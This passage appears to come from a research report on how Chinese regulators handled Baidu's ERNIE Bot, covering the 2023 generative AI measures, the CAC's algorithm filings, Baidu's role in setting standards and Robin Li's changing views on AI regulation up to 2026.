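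The ban on profiling would have affected Baidu's main source of income, online advertising, which brought in more than half of its revenue in the first quarter of 2023. Li said in August that the company was using ERNIE and ERNIE Bot to improve how it targeted advertisements, and advertisers could learn a good deal about what people want from their conversations with a chatbot. The final text dropped the ban, though China's personal information law still applied. The fine was trivial for a company with quarterly revenue of 31 billion yuan. Suspension was the serious threat to Baidu, and it remained in the final text.

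The revision also kept the controls on political content, though it relaxed the demands that were technically hardest to meet. Both versions require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. In a scholarly article on the measures, Zou and Zhang describe the safety of information content as a particular concern.

### Who asked for the changes?

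The CAC has not explained why it revised the draft. Mark's *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) noted the more supportive tone of the final version. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) described that version as "watered-down" and as a sign that Beijing endorsed the industry. Neither names anyone who pressed for the changes.

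Some advice was public, such as a commentary on the draft by Han Kun Law Offices (2023), with suggestions for dealing with problems it might cause in practice. No submission from Baidu has come to light. Li said in May that the company talked regularly with the authorities and "actively" shared its views, so Baidu could have objected to parts of the draft. He did not say whether it had, and in public he mostly praised the text.

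According to the official order issuing the measures, a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed and a week after Li's call with investors. His speech in Qufu came a month too late to affect that decision. However, six other government departments also had to agree, and the order does not include the dates when they did, so the text may have changed again before 10 July.

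Those departments are a plausible source of the friendlier language. The CAC, whose main job is to control online content, issued the April draft alone. The co-signatories of the final text included the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission, whose work includes promoting new technology and supporting chips, computing power and shared data. This is an inference from who signed, but it explains the changes at least as well as lobbying by Baidu does. The revisions also helped every other Chinese developer, so Baidu's benefit from them is weak evidence that it caused them.

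### Waiting after the rules took effect

The Interim Measures came into force on 15 August, and ERNIE Bot was still in testing when Li spoke to investors on 22 August. Fong asked whether the new rules meant that approval was imminent. Li replied that the final text was "more a pro-innovation than regulation" compared with the earlier version, according to Baidu's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2023). The transcript in Baidu's *BIDU Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) has "co-innovation", which makes little sense in context.

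Li's description is fair as a comparison with the April draft but too generous to the rules themselves, which still made Baidu responsible for what its bot produced and let regulators shut the service down. Li accepted that worries about privacy, intellectual property and ethics justified "certain regulatory requirements". He said the government had increasingly recognised ERNIE, and cited Baidu's place on the LLM standards task force as a national endorsement. But he had no release date, and Baidu was still waiting for permission to put the bot into its consumer apps.

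Permission came nine days later, and from 31 August anyone could download ERNIE Bot from an app store or use it on Baidu's website. TechNode described the July regulation as requiring a licence, but the text requires only an assessment and a filing, and the CAC had removed the draft's statement that these must come before launch. Baidu still waited for permission, which is strong evidence that in practice it needed the CAC's consent to release the bot.

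Li said that opening the bot to hundreds of millions of people would bring in a great deal of feedback, which Baidu would use to improve the model faster. The wait had deprived Baidu of most of that feedback since March. At least 107 days passed between the application and the release, and probably more, since Baidu had applied before the May call. Filings usually took less time that year.

### How many companies won approval?

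Reports of the first batch give different numbers, mainly because they count different things. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, lists eight organisations that opened their models on 31 August after receiving approval:

- Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok;
- the AI companies SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

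Dong, a reporter at the technology news site TechNode, also counts eight approved organisations, all based in Beijing or Shanghai. Adding Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, which were still preparing to launch, brings the total to eleven. Alibaba was not on the list but would be the twelfth, since a source in its cloud unit said that its chatbot had completed the filing process. Bloomberg wrote only of "a handful" because it relied on unnamed sources and on companies that confirmed their own approval. It also reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had approval but had not yet introduced its service, which conflicts with Fan's account. The CAC did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Eight is the best figure for approvals on the day.

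The batch also tested what Li had told investors about barriers to entry. Baidu had shown its chatbot in March and had two decades of experience with censors, yet the CAC let its rivals open to the public on the same day. Three of them, Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax, were start-ups without Baidu's long record with regulators. The shared date suggests that the CAC was working to its own timetable rather than approving each company as soon as it was ready. ERNIE Bot reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in China within twelve hours, and Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent in Hong Kong.

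## Baidu's algorithm filings and standards work, and Li's later views, 2022 to 2026

Baidu first appeared in the CAC's public registers in August 2022, a year before ERNIE Bot's release. Two of its first three entries are for its search engine, and the other is for software that screens what users post.

### Baidu's entries in the registers

The CAC's first list of filed algorithms, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has 30 entries. Three belong to Beijing Baidu Netcom, one of Baidu's operating companies. No other single company has as many, though Alibaba's subsidiaries together have more. Since June 2023 the CAC has published deep synthesis algorithms in a separate series of lists. The table shows the Baidu entries in the first list and those that press and brokers' reports identified in two later lists.

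| List | Baidu algorithm | Use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Hot-search ranking | Ranks trending events in the Baidu app and on the search site |
| August 2022 | Information retrieval | Finds web pages that match a query |
| August 2022 | Content safety | Detects and deals with illegal content that users post on Baidu's news, encyclopedia, forum and other services |
| June 2023, deep synthesis | Text-to-image generation | Creates images from a written prompt |
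| June 2023, deep synthesis | PLATO large model | Produces dialogue |
| August 2024, deep synthesis | Portrait image generator | Comes with Yike, Baidu's online photo album |

Baidu probably has many more filings. The CAC published its nineteenth deep synthesis list on 30 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, a timeline of the series. The first list had 41 algorithms, and those of February, April, June and August 2024 had 266, 394, 492 and 487, Feng (2024) reported in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. Cai Peng, a Beijing lawyer, told Feng that the regulator and applicants had settled into a clearer routine. An application took about two months. By then, an entry showed that a company had done its paperwork but did little to distinguish Baidu from hundreds of other applicants.

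### What one entry discloses

The hot-search entry is a good example because the ranking affects which news millions of people see. The list has eight columns: serial number, algorithm name, category, company, products, main purpose, filing number and remarks. Baidu's algorithm is in the "ranking and selection" category, and the listed products are the Baidu app and the search website. The remarks column is blank, and the "main purpose" column has a single sentence stating that the algorithm selects search terms for trending events and ranks the events using related statistics and data on user behaviour.

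The filing number has 21 digits. The first six are the administrative code of Haidian, the Beijing district where Baidu has its headquarters. Judging from the other entries, a later digit appears to stand for the category (3 for ranking, 4 for search and filtering) and the next two for the year.

McGregor (2022), in *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*, covered the list for Fortune under a headline about "closely-guarded details". Baidu's entry gives few such details. It leaves out which statistics count, how much weight each has, and whether staff can promote a topic or take it down. Baidu could have included the last point, since Tencent's entry for its top-news ranking refers to an "intervention strategy". Baidu may not have intervened in its ranking, or it may have described the algorithm in less detail.

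The CAC received much more than it published, including the self-assessment report that every applicant submits. Outsiders can use the public entry to confirm that Baidu filed its ranking algorithm, but not to judge whether the ranking is fair or learn what officials asked Baidu to change.

The content safety entry is unusual because it registers part of Baidu's own censorship system. The provisions on algorithm recommendation cover filtering as well as promotion, so the software that finds forbidden posts for Baidu needs a filing just as the search engine does. This entry, too, gives the purpose and the products, but it does not give an error rate or explain what happens to lawful posts flagged by mistake.

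### Did the PLATO filing cover ERNIE Bot?

Accounts disagree about which Baidu algorithms were on the June 2023 list. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* includes ERNIE Bot among the 41 algorithms. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) lists Baidu's "PLATO large model algorithm" instead. The brokerage Hua'an Securities, in *首批算法备案清单发布* (2023), went through the list company by company and named two Baidu algorithms, PLATO and the image generator. These two accounts are more reliable than KrASIA's because they give the algorithms' registered names. KrASIA may have assumed that the large model Baidu registered was ERNIE Bot, its best-known one.

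PLATO is a family of models for conversation. One version, PLATO-XL, has 11 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), and Baidu trained it on 256 Nvidia chips to converse in Chinese and English, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Baidu Launches World’s Largest Dialogue Generation Model With 11 Billion Parameters*. When Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023, its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said the company had built the bot on its ERNIE and PLATO models, so the PLATO filing may have covered some of the bot's technology.

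The PLATO entry probably did not clear ERNIE Bot for release, however. Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, explains that the list separates service providers, which mainly run consumer apps, from technical supporters, which mostly serve businesses. The speech technology company iFlytek's Spark model was listed by name among the technical supporters, yet iFlytek was still preparing Spark's public launch when ERNIE Bot opened on 31 August. If an entry for Spark itself did not open Spark to the public, an entry for PLATO is unlikely to have opened ERNIE Bot. ERNIE Bot also needed a security assessment, and Li was still waiting for permission two months after the list came out.

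ERNIE Bot's own filing is more probably in the second deep synthesis list, which the CAC published on 1 September 2023, a day after the bot opened. Digital Policy Alert links that list to the authorisation of chatbots for the public, but does not name Baidu. The Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also treats filing an algorithm and filing a large model as separate applications. It dates from 2024 or later, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials handled ERNIE Bot.

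### The LLM standards task force

Baidu had meanwhile gained a role in writing technical standards. By May 2023 Chinese organisations had developed at least 79 large language models, and buyers had to rely on commercial rankings to compare them. Fan (2023) reported in *Baidu going full steam ahead to aid LLMs* that one such ranking, by the research firm IDC, placed Baidu's model first among those from 14 developers, with full marks on seven of twelve indicators. China started work on national standards for testing such models that month.

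The LLM standards task force followed on 7 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Liao (2023), in *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China’s Effort*, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Group announced the task force's leaders, guided by the Standardization Administration, the government's standards agency. Participants had to show expertise in research and industrial use, and know the relevant laws and standards. Leaders also had to suggest research topics on hardware and software, key technologies and applications.

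*Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) lists the Shanghai artificial intelligence innovation center as head of the group, with six joint leaders under it: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, the security company 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile. Liao's headline names only three companies as leaders. Baidu's vice-president Wu Tian told Fan that the company would take an active part in the overall design and the drafting.

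Six weeks later Li cited this position to investors as a sign of national-level endorsement of ERNIE. The position gave his claim some support, because a state-guided body had chosen Baidu from dozens of developers. However, the choice recognised Baidu's expertise rather than endorsing its chatbot, and five competitors received the same recognition. It also did not bring approval for release. Baidu was the only one of the six joint leaders to open a chatbot to the public on 31 August, and several companies that were not joint leaders opened theirs the same day.

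The arrangement also meant that companies helped write the tests for their own products. A developer has an interest in tests that reward what its model already does well. Involving six rivals limits that risk, because each can object to a test that favours another, but it offers less protection when all six want the same thing, such as a low pass mark or little disclosure.

### From task force to standards

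By November 2025 China had a three-part national standard on large models, covering general requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, and the maturity of a provider's services. The second part matches the task force's 2023 assignment. A case study in the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a survey of AI standards around the world, credits 360 with helping to write all three parts. The survey does not connect Baidu with any of them. Baidu probably took part, since it jointly led the task force, but how much of the text it shaped is unknown.

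The standards that matter most to the CAC came from a different body, the national cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260, which is responsible for AI security. It has published standards on the basic security of generative AI services, the security of training data and the security of data labelling (tagging examples for a model to learn from). The basic security standard is most closely connected to the assessment a chatbot needs before release. Baidu's seat on the LLM standards task force did not automatically give it a say in TC260's work, and the World Internet Conference does not mention Baidu having a role in these standards.

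TC260's standard on marking AI-generated content has more force because it is mandatory. In March 2025 the CAC and three other departments issued measures that require labels on such content, and the standard specifies how to apply them. Six practice guides explain the requirements for different types of content. Baidu has to comply with the standard whether or not its engineers helped draft it.

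Baidu had a small part in the survey, supplying one of the listed contributors, Jiang Xiaolin, while iFlytek supplied four. The appendix describes what organisations including iFlytek and 360 have done to put responsible AI standards into practice, but it has no entry for Baidu. The survey's examples of companies whose experts are regularly active in international and national standards bodies include Alibaba, Huawei and iFlytek, but not Baidu. This doesn't prove that Baidu has withdrawn from standards work. Alibaba and Huawei have no entry in the appendix either, and companies that want publicity may have been keener to offer a case study.

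More groups also write AI standards now. Besides TC260, separate national committees or groups deal with data, with models and AI agents, and with the social effects of AI. The industry ministry has its own AI standards committee, with more than 500 member organisations in eight working groups. In 2024 the government set a target of at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Being one of six joint leaders in 2023 gave Baidu a prominent place in a new field, but that probably counts for less now that so many other groups are involved.

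### The ethics committee

Baidu set up an ethics committee in October 2023 to "guide the practices of technology professionals". *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models* (Lim, 2023) quotes this phrase from the company's earnings statement but does not report who sits on the committee or whether it can stop a product. Without those details, it is unclear whether the committee limits what Baidu does or only advises its staff.

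The state was already building a system of ethics review. The government took comments on draft trial measures for reviewing science and technology from 14 April to 3 May 2023, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023). In May the industry ministry set up its own ethics committee and another of outside experts, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* for that month. The final measures, which took effect on 1 December, require organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up a review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

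Baidu set up its committee about two months before the rules came into force. Compliance explains the timing better than a new interest in ethics, since Li had taken up the subject five years earlier. The 2023 measures made mandatory part of what he had proposed as good practice for large companies.

### Li on regulation and risk after ERNIE Bot's release

Shortly before the release, Li sounded more worried about advanced AI than he had in 2019, when he said machines would never dominate people. In an interview that Fan quoted in July 2023, he said countries with advanced AI must cooperate on rules to keep the technology from getting out of control. He did not say what the rules should require or who would enforce them.

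Once the bot was public, he spoke more about commercial obstacles. In November 2023 he warned that American restrictions on advanced chips could force China's many large language models to consolidate, though Baidu had stockpiled enough chips for the near term. Lim's article also quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said that Chinese developers were focusing on business uses and that any discussion of AI risk in China would be "very much a government-driven thing". Triolo was speaking of the industry in general, but his description fits Li's public remarks since then.

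In a January 2026 interview with TIME, Li discussed both the benefits and drawbacks of AI. According to the abstract of *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), he argued that applications matter more than chips or models alone. He contrasted China's practical policy with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In 2015 he had held up the Manhattan Project as a model for "China Brain", so he had changed his mind about the comparison, or at least about how to use it.

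He also acknowledged that China and the United States share concerns about lost jobs and AI's energy use. He had become more cautious about employment since 2023, when he said in Tianjin that large models would create jobs rather than reduce them. Both concerns are about the effects of AI that works as intended. The abstract does not mention misuse, systems that escape control, or what regulators should do about either.

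By November 2026, Li was warning mainly about AI's financial returns. On 17 November, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, he called the moment "most urgent" because most companies had yet to see meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI. He said the much-discussed AI bubble could become real if that continued. Infrastructure spending had been heavy and models had improved quickly, but applications had spread less than expected, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026).

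Li's remedy was for companies to reorganise. Employees might take on several roles, firms could turn working experience into reusable digital knowledge, and people and AI agents could share data across a workflow. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) attributes the remark about safety to the other speaker, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree. He said safety would become a crucial challenge as robots entered more real-world settings.

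Li did mention safety at the summit, saying that robotaxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers. He presented safety as a reason to adopt a product that Baidu sells, whereas Wang described it as a problem still to solve. News reports and an abstract cover only part of what Li said on these occasions, so he may have discussed regulation at greater length. Still, the reports of his 2026 remarks contain no clear equivalent of his request in Qufu in June 2023 for laws, institutions and ethical standards.

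This change may reflect Baidu's position as much as Li's beliefs. In early 2023 Baidu needed permission to release its chatbot, and he had good reason to show officials that he took their concerns seriously. Three years later Chinese users had hundreds of approved services to choose from, and Baidu's more pressing problem was earning a return on its investment.

### Baidu's standing in Beijing

Li was reportedly absent when Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in February 2025, two years after Li lost his CPPCC seat. His absence is weak evidence that the leadership no longer saw him as one of the industry's main representatives, because organisers have to balance industries, regions and generations, and no official reason for it is known. He is unlikely to have been in serious disfavour, since he had a place on the APEC panel at a summit in China the following year.

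The treatment of Baidu's products is a better guide, and it suggests ordinary regulation. The CAC let ERNIE Bot open to the public with the first group of chatbots and continued to accept Baidu's filings. No public penalty against ERNIE Bot is known. The toughest known action against a Baidu AI service concerned Apollo Go, after its cars stopped across Wuhan in March 2026. The freeze on new permits that followed also applied to Baidu's competitors.
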